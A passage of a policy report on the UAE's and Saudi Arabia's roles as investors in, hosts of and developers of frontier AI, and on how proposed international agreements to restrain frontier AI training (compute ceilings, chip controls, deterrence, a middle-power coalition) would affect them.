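# The UAE and Saudi Arabia as hosts, investors or developers of frontier AI

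## The two states, their companies and the question

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are oil-exporting monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula that have become large participants in artificial intelligence (AI) over about ten years. Their state-backed funds own shares in the American companies that build the most capable AI systems. Both countries are building data centres filled with American chips, and each has its own language models, with Arabic as a speciality. Some researchers and officials want states to agree on limits to the most capable AI because they think it could become dangerous. If such an agreement restricted who may build these systems, would the UAE and Saudi Arabia lose something they want, or only something they could do without?

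It is fairly easy to find out what the two states do, but harder to find out what they want from it, because the same purchase can serve several aims. A government that buys shares in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, may want profit, goodwill in Washington, or a first step towards building the same thing at home. Few people make these decisions, and they rarely explain them in full. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a working paper from Rice University's Baker Institute, attributes the Gulf monarchies' speed in moving into AI to this concentration of power, but warns that it can also lead to unproductive investments and sudden policy reversals. He sees no coordinated approach to AI among the monarchies. The aims of Abu Dhabi and Riyadh may therefore differ, and may change after 2026.

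### What it takes to build a frontier model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text, code or images well. Inference is running the trained model to answer people's requests. Both need computing power, or compute, which in practice means specialised chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia.

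The FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, serves as the unit for the size of a training run. For ordinary language models a common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens),

where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training, so 10,000 of them would need around 18 days.

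A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026. Developing one requires enough compute, but also data, methods and experienced researchers. Much of the equipment that serves inference can also do training, at least if fast links connect the chips. This is partly why outsiders pay attention to where the chips are.

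### Investing, hosting, adapting and training

Investing means buying shares in AI companies in other countries, or in the buildings and machines they use there. In July 2026 MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, and its partners completed the purchase of Aligned Data Centres, a Texas company worth about $40 billion with 51 campuses and 6.4 gigawatts (GW) of operational and planned capacity, according to *AIP, MGX, BlackRock's GIP close $40 billion acquisition of Aligned Data Centres* (2026), a dispatch from WAM, the UAE's state news agency. This counts as investing, even though the assets are data centres, because the campuses are in Virginia, Texas, Brazil and other places outside the UAE.

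A state is a host when the chips are on its territory but foreign companies operate them or do most of the computing on them. The largest example in the Gulf is the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, part of which is for OpenAI.

To adapt a model, a local team takes one that another developer has trained and published and trains it further, for instance on Arabic text or government documents. This usually takes only a small fraction of the compute used to train the original. The adapted model can be useful and carry a national name, but most of its capabilities come from the foreign developer's work.

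Training one's own model means starting from random numbers and paying for the whole run. Only this activity could make either state a frontier developer, though most models trained from scratch are far from the frontier. An agreement that capped the size of training runs would directly restrict it, but would probably not restrict adapting a published model. The cap would affect the other two activities, holding shares in foreign companies and renting computing to them, indirectly, by changing the value of the shares and how much computing those companies still wanted to rent.

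### Who decides in the UAE

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Abu Dhabi, which holds most of the country's oil and sovereign wealth, matters most for AI. Its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's president. His brother Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser, is the central figure in AI. He chairs both the technology company G42 and MGX. Because he both oversees investments in American AI and advises on the country's security, it is risky to treat either company's decisions as purely commercial.

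Sheikh Tahnoon formed G42 in 2018. It has developed language models, built applications and invested in data centres. Its data-centre company, Khazna, operates most of the data centres in the UAE. Alexander names G42 and MGX as Khazna's owners, but the American private equity firm Silver Lake also bought a stake when the Emirati telecoms company e& sold its 40%. MGX dates from 2024. According to Alexander, AI had come to need more capital than G42 could supply, so G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, created MGX as a dedicated investor. Mubadala also owns part of G42. Because these holdings overlap, board seats are probably a better guide to control than shareholdings. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, and Peng Xiao, who runs G42, both sit on MGX's board, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs.

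MGX holds stakes in OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026. Some of MGX's money now comes from outside investors, who expect a return. It raised $49 billion for its first fund from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). In October 2026 the board discussed selling some holdings to give investors cash early, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026). An owner that mainly wanted influence over the American companies would have less reason to sell, although MGX could sell some holdings and still want both influence and returns.

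Two research bodies are somewhat separate from this group. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi government laboratory, makes the Falcon language models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the UAE established in 2019, teaches graduate students and produces models. Neither has to satisfy outside shareholders, so their choice of models to train may be better evidence of national ambition than MGX's purchases.

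### Who decides in Saudi Arabia

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's main sovereign wealth fund. PIF describes its mandate as transforming the Saudi economy and earning sustainable returns, in that order. The crown prince also chairs Humain, the company through which the kingdom now does most of its AI work.

Humain began in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, and immediately made chip deals with Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI deals in 2025 reveal ambitious national strategies* (2025). It then absorbed much of the country's existing AI work. PIF transferred an older subsidiary, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, to Humain, according to the joint statement in Zawya's *PIF and Aramco agree for Aramco to acquire a significant minority stake*. Humain also took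 over the Arabic language model ALLaM from the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), a government body created in 2019 that leads on AI regulation and development. Its business now covers data centres, cloud computing, models and applications.

Aramco, the national oil company, has owned 49% of Humain since 1 November 2026, and PIF has kept the other 51%. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, plus AI, computing and digital assets, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. The Saudi state also controls Aramco, so the deal splits the cost of Humain between two state-controlled entities and leaves the government in control.

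Humain wants 3 GW of AI data centres by 2030, and Alexander puts the cost of 1 GW at $10–20 billion or more. The whole plan would therefore cost at least $30–60 billion, of which Aramco's $2.6 billion covers between 4% and 9%. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, intends to sign up customers first and then use their contracts to attract lenders and outside shareholders, with a separate fund for the chips, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). Humain would then have to build what its customers will rent, which favours hosting, whatever its owners might prefer. Aramco also plans to use Humain's services across its own oil, gas and chemicals operations.

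The main research institution outside Humain is King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), on the Red Sea coast, which also trains AI researchers.

The UAE divides AI work among different bodies, so one can look separately at what the government pays TII to do and what it pays MGX to do. Saudi Arabia has put hosting, investing and model-building into one company, Humain, with one budget. This makes it harder to tell from Saudi spending which of the three the crown prince values.

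### Money and electricity

Both states bring capital and energy to AI, but neither designs leading chips or has long experience of building frontier models. PIF (2026) reported assets of more than $900 billion at the end of 2025, up from $150 billion in 2015. Mubadala reported $385 billion for the same date, according to WAM's *Mubadala assets under management grow 17% to AED1.4 trillion* (2026). The largest of Abu Dhabi's other funds, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, has around $1.2 trillion, according to an outside estimate that Alexander cites.

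These totals overstate how much money is available for AI. About 76% of PIF's assets are inside the kingdom, in Saudi companies, property and building projects, according to Okaz's *2.57 تريليون ريال استثمارات «PIF» المحلية.. 76% من إجمالي الأصول*, a Saudi newspaper's summary of the fund's annual report. The international portfolio came to 663 billion riyals, or about $177 billion, and the treasury portfolio to about $35 billion. By comparison, OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in 2026, which MGX helped to lead, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). Mubadala invested $39 billion across all sectors in 2025. Both states can buy meaningful stakes in frontier companies, but funding one of their own year after year would be a much heavier commitment, and probably heavier for Saudi Arabia because so much of its fund is already invested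 at home.

Gulf power is probably cheap, as people often say, but its price is hard to compare directly with American prices. The best-known figure comes from a Saudi state tender of October 2025, in which the 1.4 GW Najran solar project won a contract at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, which Alexander ranks as the second-lowest price ever for a solar plant. That price covers only what one plant produces while the sun shines. A data centre also runs at night, and its operator must also pay for batteries or gas-fired power and for the grid, so comparing 1.1 cents with an American company's electricity bill would be misleading.

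For nuclear power, Alexander compares building costs, though not prices, with those in the United States. He puts the UAE's 5.6 GW Barakah plant at about $5 million per megawatt, less than a third of the cost of the newest American reactor, but cautions that nuclear costs are less transparent than solar ones. Gulf power stations have also traditionally bought their gas well below market prices, so any saving this brings a data centre is income that the state gives up.

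Heat offsets part of the advantage. For every unit of electricity that reaches the computers, the average data centre in the region draws about 1.8 units in total, mostly because of cooling, compared with 1.54 worldwide. A Gulf operator therefore needs power about 14% cheaper than the world average to have the same electricity bill, although better liquid cooling narrows the gap. Speed may matter more than price. Alexander notes that Gulf governments can take large power projects from plan to operation within a few years and face no public opposition to data centres, whereas local campaigns in the United States have blocked or delayed dozens of them. However, Iran attacked American-operated data centres in the region during the war that began in February 2026.

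### Main events, 2017–2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The UAE launches a national AI strategy and appoints the world's first minister for AI | Alexander |
| 2018 | Sheikh Tahnoon forms G42 | Alexander |
| 2019 | Saudi Arabia establishes SDAIA; the UAE establishes MBZUAI | Alexander |
| 2024 | Mubadala buys into Anthropic in March; the newly formed MGX invests in OpenAI in October | Alexander |
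| May 2025 | Saudi Arabia launches Humain; Abu Dhabi announces a 5 GW data-centre campus | Alexander |
| January 2026 | Saudi Arabia pays $3 billion for about 1.2% of xAI | Alexander |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel go to war with Iran, which then attacks American-operated data centres in the Gulf | Alexander |
| 1 July 2026 | MGX announces that its first fund has raised $49 billion | The National |
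| 21 July 2026 | MGX and partners complete the purchase of Aligned Data Centres | WAM |
| 1 November 2026 | Aramco and PIF announce that Aramco has completed its purchase of 49% of Humain | Arab News |

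## What an agreement to restrain frontier AI would ask of the Gulf

No international agreement limits frontier AI, so what Abu Dhabi and Riyadh would be asked to do depends on which proposal governments adopt. Three proposals cover most of the range. One would set a low ceiling on training for every country. Another would rely on the great powers to hold each other back, and would control who else can get advanced chips. In the third, countries that cannot win the race to build the most capable AI would join together to stop it. The proposals mainly address the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and they focus on the superpowers. Their implications for an investor or host in the Gulf are therefore mostly inference.

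### A low ceiling for everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The institute's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

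The draft sorts training runs by size. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without permission. From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, open its code and data to review, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, although the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.

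These numbers are well below the frontier, so the ceiling would stop many national-model projects that are nowhere near it. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would be six times over the limit. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 10 billion parameters could be trained on about 17 trillion tokens before reaching it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and TII's Falcon 180B, from 2023, was probably above it too.

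Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for two years, a training run at the ceiling would produce a model as capable as one that had previously taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit on computation alone would become less effective, so the draft also restricts research. Members could not carry out, fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work on better general training methods, on training spread across scattered sites, or on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, would still be allowed.

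For MBZUAI and KAUST, the restriction on teaching could matter as much as the one on training, because graduate AI programmes teach, among other things, how to improve models. Work on Arabic might also be affected. The draft counts data curation and ways of splitting text into tokens among the methods used to create frontier models, and a laboratory adapting a model to Arabic may well change both. Above 10²² FLOP, the laboratory could use only techniques on the approved list.

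The controls on chips would apply to any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to find all such clusters, place them in declared facilities, and register the location, type and number of the chips. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chip. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, but inspectors would have continuous access, possibly with cameras, power measurements and a way to switch chips off remotely. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off.

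The threshold is 16 H100s because, under fairly optimistic assumptions, that many would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Ten thousand H100s, at the speed assumed earlier for real training, would pass the ceiling in about three days. A government that hosted even a modest commercial data centre would therefore have enough chips on its territory for a serious violation, whoever owned them.

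In return, members could keep running existing models and could normally buy chips, which outsiders normally could not. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but don't quantify either. Only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council at first, each with a veto, though they could admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". The UAE might claim such leverage because it owns shares in the leading AI companies and hosts their machines, while Saudi Arabia's claim looks weaker for now.

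The UAE and Saudi Arabia would not obviously do better by staying outside the agreement. MIRI argues in a separate post that it could work without every state, provided that its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. If this is right, both Gulf states would lose their chip supply by refusing to join, since most of their chips are American. They would also find it difficult to hide a large site. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s.

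### A few developers, and access for the rest

A different kind of bargain would let a few states or companies build the most capable systems while the others gave up trying in return for access to the results. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the obvious precedent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) comes fairly close to this, although it never spells out such an exchange and sets no ceiling on training.

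Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the very capabilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Scher and colleagues answer the second point with chip inspections. Their answer to the first is weaker, as they expect leaders to accept a halt once they understand the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues rely instead on a threat they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one power tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, starting with spying and covert sabotage and, in the worst case, going as far as missile strikes on data centres.

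This restraint applies mainly to superpowers. For everyone else, the strategy relies on nonproliferation, which here means keeping chips and dangerous models away from "rogue actors", namely terrorists and small pariah states. Sellers of advanced chips would apply for a licence that names the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. The chips could report roughly where they were, stop working without periodic authorisation, or block training while still allowing inference.

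The UAE and Saudi Arabia are neither superpowers nor rogue actors in this sense. Hendrycks and colleagues would let "responsible states" have models that could serve as weapons, but give no test of responsibility. In practice the licensing authority might decide, and they suggest the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security for that role. They also imagine a later period of reduced tension in which states develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with "negotiated benefit-sharing". The controls they propose for the Gulf are fairly concrete, but they do not say who would negotiate the benefits or what share a country such as Saudi Arabia could expect.

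Forethought, a research organisation, expects American companies to develop superintelligence in American data centres. It advises middle powers, states with real influence that cannot match a superpower, to bargain with the United States using its need for their help against China. It particularly addresses liberal democracies with influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Gulf states could try the same approach, but Washington could probably replace their money and electricity, at a price, whereas almost nobody else can make Taiwan's chips. And if the decisive work did happen inside the United States, hosting other work would give Abu Dhabi or Riyadh little influence over it.

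### An agreement led by middle powers

A third proposal starts from a country that can neither build superintelligence itself nor persuade the superpowers to stop. Such a country may fall back on what the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager", in which it allies itself with a superpower and hopes that its ally will still respect its sovereignty after gaining an overwhelming advantage through AI. The wager succeeds only if the superpower keeps its AI from causing a catastrophe and then behaves well towards a partner it no longer needs, and the weaker state controls neither of these.

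This describes fairly well what both Gulf states are doing, since they have built their AI plans around American companies and chips. But their course is a wager only if superintelligence is likely to arrive and to give its owner that kind of advantage. A government that doubts either would see an ordinary alliance with a useful supplier. The two states' purchases don't show which view their rulers hold.

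The proposed alternative is a binding agreement among middle powers that takes effect once its members account for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would adopt a system of limits and inspections, such as the articles of the MIRI draft on training, chips and research, and press other countries to join. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member crossed agreed red lines, members would respond together with tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence, as they would against an armed attack. Acting together is meant to spread the burden of any retaliation, and the hope is that each superpower would eventually rather join than be the last one outside.

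Washington could pull members away from the agreement one at a time, offering one chips and threatening another with tariffs. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would be unusually easy to pull away because their chips depend on American licences, and their funds hold shares in American companies that also rent, or plan to rent, their data centres. Neither seems a likely early member. They would not be essential to meeting the 20% thresholds, since both have small populations and modest economies by world standards, but a coalition without them would have less capital and fewer chips.

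The proposal also depends on acting early. If a superpower believed superintelligence was within reach, it might accept very large temporary losses to build it, and economic isolation would then have little effect.

### The four activities under each design

The table assumes that both Gulf states comply with each design. For the middle-power coalition, it also assumes that members adopt MIRI's limits and that the United States has not joined.

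| Activity | Low ceiling | Deterrence and chip controls | Middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing | Free, but funding prohibited research is banned | Free | As under the low ceiling; sanctions could reach American holdings |
| Hosting | Inspected above 16 H100-equivalents; training above the limits banned | Licensed and inspected; no cap on training | Inspected; training above the limits banned, even for American tenants |
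| Adapting | Free to 10²² FLOP, inspected to 10²³, banned above | Free, but the most dangerous models would no longer be published | As under the low ceiling |
| Training | Free to 10²² FLOP, inspected to 10²⁴, banned above | No cap; a bid for dominance invites sabotage | As under the low ceiling |

The MIRI draft would restrict the adaptation of existing models, which a simple cap on large training runs would not. Its limit of 10²³ FLOP would allow a 70-billion-parameter model about 240 billion tokens of further training, with inspection beginning at about 24 billion. Most fine-tuning would fit easily within that limit, but extended training on Arabic text might not. A 400-billion-parameter model would reach the limit after only about 42 billion tokens. The rule would also apply to a state's own older models. TII could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to improve an existing Falcon model, but up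 to ten times as much to train a new one from scratch.

If the United States joined the agreement, MGX could keep its shares in OpenAI and Anthropic under the low ceiling, because both companies would have stopped the prohibited work. The shares would probably be worth much less, since their price presumably reflects models that the companies could no longer build. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Investing in a developer in a country outside the agreement would raise a legal problem. Buying new shares from the developer would fund its research. It is unclear from the draft whether MGX could instead buy existing shares from another investor, which would give the developer no money directly.

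Limits on chip supply might affect hosts more than inspections would. The Executive Council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing for replacement and "modest expansion for approved applications". Abu Dhabi's 5 GW campus and Humain's 3 GW target both depend on a great deal of expansion. A limit would favour whichever of the two states had more chips installed when it took effect. Those chips could still earn money by running existing models, and operators could slow the links between them to prevent large-scale training while still allowing inference. A host whose tenants mainly wanted inference would therefore lose much less than one that had hoped to attract training.

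Under *Superintelligence Strategy*, a host faces no ceiling but takes on a physical risk. If an American company used the Abu Dhabi campus for a project that China saw as a bid for dominance, the target for sabotage would be in the UAE. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities and using inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. Iran's attacks on American-operated data centres in 2026 were part of a conventional war, not this kind of deterrence, but they showed that an adversary can reach such sites in the Gulf.

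Gulf laboratories can adapt only the models that other developers publish, so the same strategy would limit them even though it appears not to restrict adaptation itself. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on releasing the parameters of models above certain danger levels, such as those with the skills of an expert virologist. As capabilities rose, fewer of the best models would be available to adapt. TII would also have to withhold the parameters of any Falcon model that exceeded those levels.

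The UAE would probably give up the most as a host under the middle-power agreement. As a member, it would have to stop American tenants from training above the limits in its territory while their competitors in the United States continued. It is less clear whether it could keep renting them machines for inference, because the proposal restricts trade in AI hardware, software and services without settling that case. Washington could also withhold the next shipment of chips. Saudi Arabia would face the same choice, and Humain would find it hard to borrow against its customers' contracts, as it plans to, if a trade barrier separated it from its main potential customers.

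None of these designs gives either state a role by name. The UAE and Saudi Arabia do not appear in Articles I to XII of the MIRI draft, which set out its institutions and limits, or in the main chapters of *Superintelligence Strategy*. The outline of the middle-power agreement lists no prospective members. By default the two would be ordinary members under the MIRI draft, licensed buyers under *Superintelligence Strategy*, and possible recruits to the middle-power agreement. The closest parallel to a Gulf state in *Superintelligence Strategy* is probably its example of a facility in Singapore that receives chips under a valid licence and then illegally sends them on to China. The example suggests that the paper treats a rich trading hub partly as a place from which chips might be diverted.

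### How near an agreement is

Agreement on any of these terms still looks distant. In September 2026 the United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). This followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation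 and competition* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. None of the announced steps limits the training of AI models. MIRI considers it plausible that a treaty would begin with secure channels between senior officials, followed by negotiations on verifiable limits, with other countries joining only after Washington and Beijing had developed the main commitments. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would then have little chance to shape the terms, unless they used their links with American companies to influence Washington beforehand.

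## The view that hosting and investing are enough

How much the UAE or Saudi Arabia would lose under an agreement banning frontier training depends partly on whether it wants a frontier model of its own. Many officials and analysts describe aims that don't require one. On this view, both states want income that will outlast oil, a role in the AI supply chain that others would find hard to fill, the best available models for their ministries and companies, and American protection. They can pursue all of these by hosting American computing, owning shares in American companies and buying those companies' models. If so, the ban would do them little direct harm, and they would care much more about how the agreement affected their chip supplies, data-centre tenants and share prices.

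### The argument and its gap

The argument has five premises, some about what the governments wish for and some about the means of getting it.

1. Both governments mainly want income after oil, a secure place in the supply chain, the best models for their own use, and American protection (wishes).
2. Hosting and investing can provide the income and the place in the supply chain (means).
3. Buying access can provide the models (means).
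4. Alignment with Washington can provide the protection (means).
5. Neither government has another strong reason to want its own frontier model, such as prestige, military power or fear of losing access (wishes).

There is more evidence about what the Gulf states can do than about what they want. Even if they cannot compete with American and Chinese developers, it doesn't follow that they are after something else, because a government can want a frontier model and also judge that it would never catch up.

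A government's reason for not developing a frontier model would matter under a restraint agreement. If it has held back only because the leaders move too fast, a halt would remove that obstacle. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model of a given capability. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, unless a ban on research slowed the improvement. The agreement would therefore require this government to give up its goal just as it came within reach, while a government that never wanted a frontier model would give up almost nothing.

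### Exporting computing instead of oil

Saudi ministers have made the economic case most openly. In January 2026 the economy minister, Faisal Alibrahim, said that non-oil activities had reached about 55% of GDP, according to Semafor's *Saudi economy hits new levels of oil independence* (2026). By most estimates at the time, the government still needed an oil price of around $90 a barrel to balance its budget, while the expected average was $60.

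At Davos a year earlier, before Humain existed, finance minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan had proposed data as a new export. Merani (2025), in *We will treat foreign data centres like embassies say Saudis*, quotes him as saying that foreign companies could use Saudi energy inside the kingdom and "export their data". Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia to become global data export hub* gives the remark as "Instead of exporting oil, we will export data." The kingdom is the exporter in this second version, whereas in the first it sells power, land and legal protection to the foreign companies that own the data. Al-Jadaan also asked "where is our competitive advantage within the value chain of AI" and listed cheap solar power, state-owned land and quick licensing, all of which help a host more than a developer.

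Tareq Amin of Humain talks about tenants in much the same way. When Oxford Business Group asked him in *Essential partners Tareq Amin CEO Humain on creating innovation sovereignty* how the kingdom could build enough capacity to lead in model training, he said to "secure compute offtake agreements first", meaning customers' commitments to buy, and then build. Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity* reports that only about 1% of Humain's customers for AI processing in 2025 came from inside the kingdom. One would expect that of an export business, although a company a few months old may not have found its local customers yet.

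But in Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, Amin calls Humain "full-stack", with models and applications as well as infrastructure. Martin (2026) writes in *The 'Switzerland' of AI* that Amin sees the project as an audacious bet on joining the United States and China as an AI superpower. Humain could therefore be using hosting to pay for larger ambitions.

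Emirati officials also compare computing with energy. Mansoor Al Mansoori, who runs G42's international business, says the UAE wants to "export intelligence responsibly as we have long exported energy", according to Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel*. The UAE could do this by running OpenAI's models for customers in Africa and Asia, without training any of its own.

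### Alignment and protection

In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, told an AI exhibition there: "The UAE is all in on American tech. We are not hedging." He added that the country was not diversifying away from American suppliers, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). This is the most direct official support for the view that hosting and investing are enough, but it concerns only suppliers. A government could rely entirely on American chips and still hope to train a frontier model on them.

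Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, takes the UAE as its example of alignment "from a position of strength". It says Abu Dhabi gave up aiming for full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and large investment in infrastructure. Abu Dhabi used its capital, energy and location to get good terms, and became "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Chatham House adds that alignment can be the most rational course for a state that faces acute security threats. The UAE is such a state, since it is within range of Iranian missiles.

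If Chatham House is right, the UAE once wanted more independence and gave it up in a bargain with Washington. The wish could return if Washington stopped keeping its side. Chatham House warns that an aligned state has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change, and calls alignment a bet that the superpower will remain willing to provide access. The "Vassal's Wager" concerns a later period, but the UAE's strong position in 2026 already depends on American companies being short of money and electricity, and may not last much longer than those shortages.

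### Would anyone miss them?

The supply-chain argument is that American companies will come to depend on Gulf machines and money, so Washington will hesitate to cut the Gulf states off or leave them undefended. The Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington, says the United States needs Gulf energy and capital to build more computing capacity, and the Gulf needs American chips and technical talent. It says the core goal of the six Gulf monarchies is to become a "critical and trusted AI node".

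It estimates that all six together could account for 5–10% of the new AI chips installed worldwide over the next decade, if Washington approves the exports. Losing a supplier of that size would be expensive for American companies but probably not crippling. Chatham House's example of real leverage is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, which are harder to replace than Gulf electricity and capital.

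Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an oil and gas conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 that energy was his biggest challenge, according to Gulf News' *ADNOC partners with OpenAI and G42 to revolutionize energy sector with AI* (2026). This may be partly courtesy, since he was speaking to energy executives in a country from which his company was seeking money. Still, the Gulf states can have some influence even if they are replaceable. A company that has filled a data centre in Abu Dhabi cannot move the work quickly if it has no spare power elsewhere. That leverage lasts until a replacement can be built, which takes perhaps a few years. It would help with contract terms and chip licences, but would be a weak basis for expecting military protection over decades.

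The Middle East Institute recommends a regional system capable of training frontier models. American tenants could do that training, but the institute also wants the Gulf to develop its own talent and models. It therefore supports the premises about hosting but not the conclusion that hosting is enough.

### ADNOC buys a model

The Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC), a large state company, chose to buy AI. On 2 November 2026 it signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and G42 to use OpenAI Frontier, a platform for coordinating AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. ADNOC will first use it to plan oil fields. Its staff currently study the rock, surface equipment and economics one after another, and the new system will combine these studies into one decision. The company expects to prepare complex plans in hours instead of months. A second set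 of agents will continuously forecast supply, demand, prices and margins to value oil while it is still underground.

The ADNOC system uses OpenAI's GPT models on machines in the UAE, according to The National's *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (2026). This lets ADNOC process its data inside the country, but does not in itself give the company control over the models' parameters.

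Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* describes three other agreements that Abu Dhabi bodies signed with OpenAI that day. One puts government rules into a form that AI can read, so it can help officials check permit applications, starting with food imports. Another applies OpenAI's models to Mubadala's investment analysis. Under the third, OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will spend five years bringing frontier models into government, business and education. A government that expected to have an equally good model of its own by 2029 would have less reason to plan on using OpenAI's until 2031, though the contract may be easy to leave. Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026) reports that the official announcement gave no sums for any of the four agreements.

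ADNOC has bought American AI for years. It introduced Microsoft's Copilot assistant across the company in November 2023, according to WAM's *ADNOC, Masdar, XRG, Microsoft to advance AI for energy, energy for AI* (2025). More than 40,000 of its employees now have ChatGPT. The government that owns ADNOC also pays TII to make the Falcon models, but ADNOC went to OpenAI when it wanted AI for some of its most valuable decisions. This is good evidence that buying can meet the needs of state companies.

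ADNOC also uses a more specialised system, ENERGYai, for work on oil reservoirs. According to Gulf News, its underlying model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on company records going back over five decades. The developer probably adapted an existing model, since company records are unlikely to contain enough general text to train one that large from scratch. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reported before the launch that ENERGYai would also use OpenAI's models. ADNOC seems to buy general-purpose models and add its own data, which foreign suppliers would find hard to get.

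The agreement is weaker evidence about what the rulers want. A government can buy GPT for its oil company this year and still hope to replace it later. The purchase may also have been part of a wider deal, because OpenAI was seeking billions of dollars from Emirati state-backed investors at the time, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals*. An investor that might anchor a $30 billion funding round can probably get better service than an ordinary customer. This would help the UAE obtain good models without building them, but only while OpenAI needs Emirati money and Washington permits the service.

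### Speeches and spending

One objection is that Otaiba's job is to please Washington, which controls chip exports. Even if the UAE planned to compete with OpenAI, he is unlikely to have announced it there.

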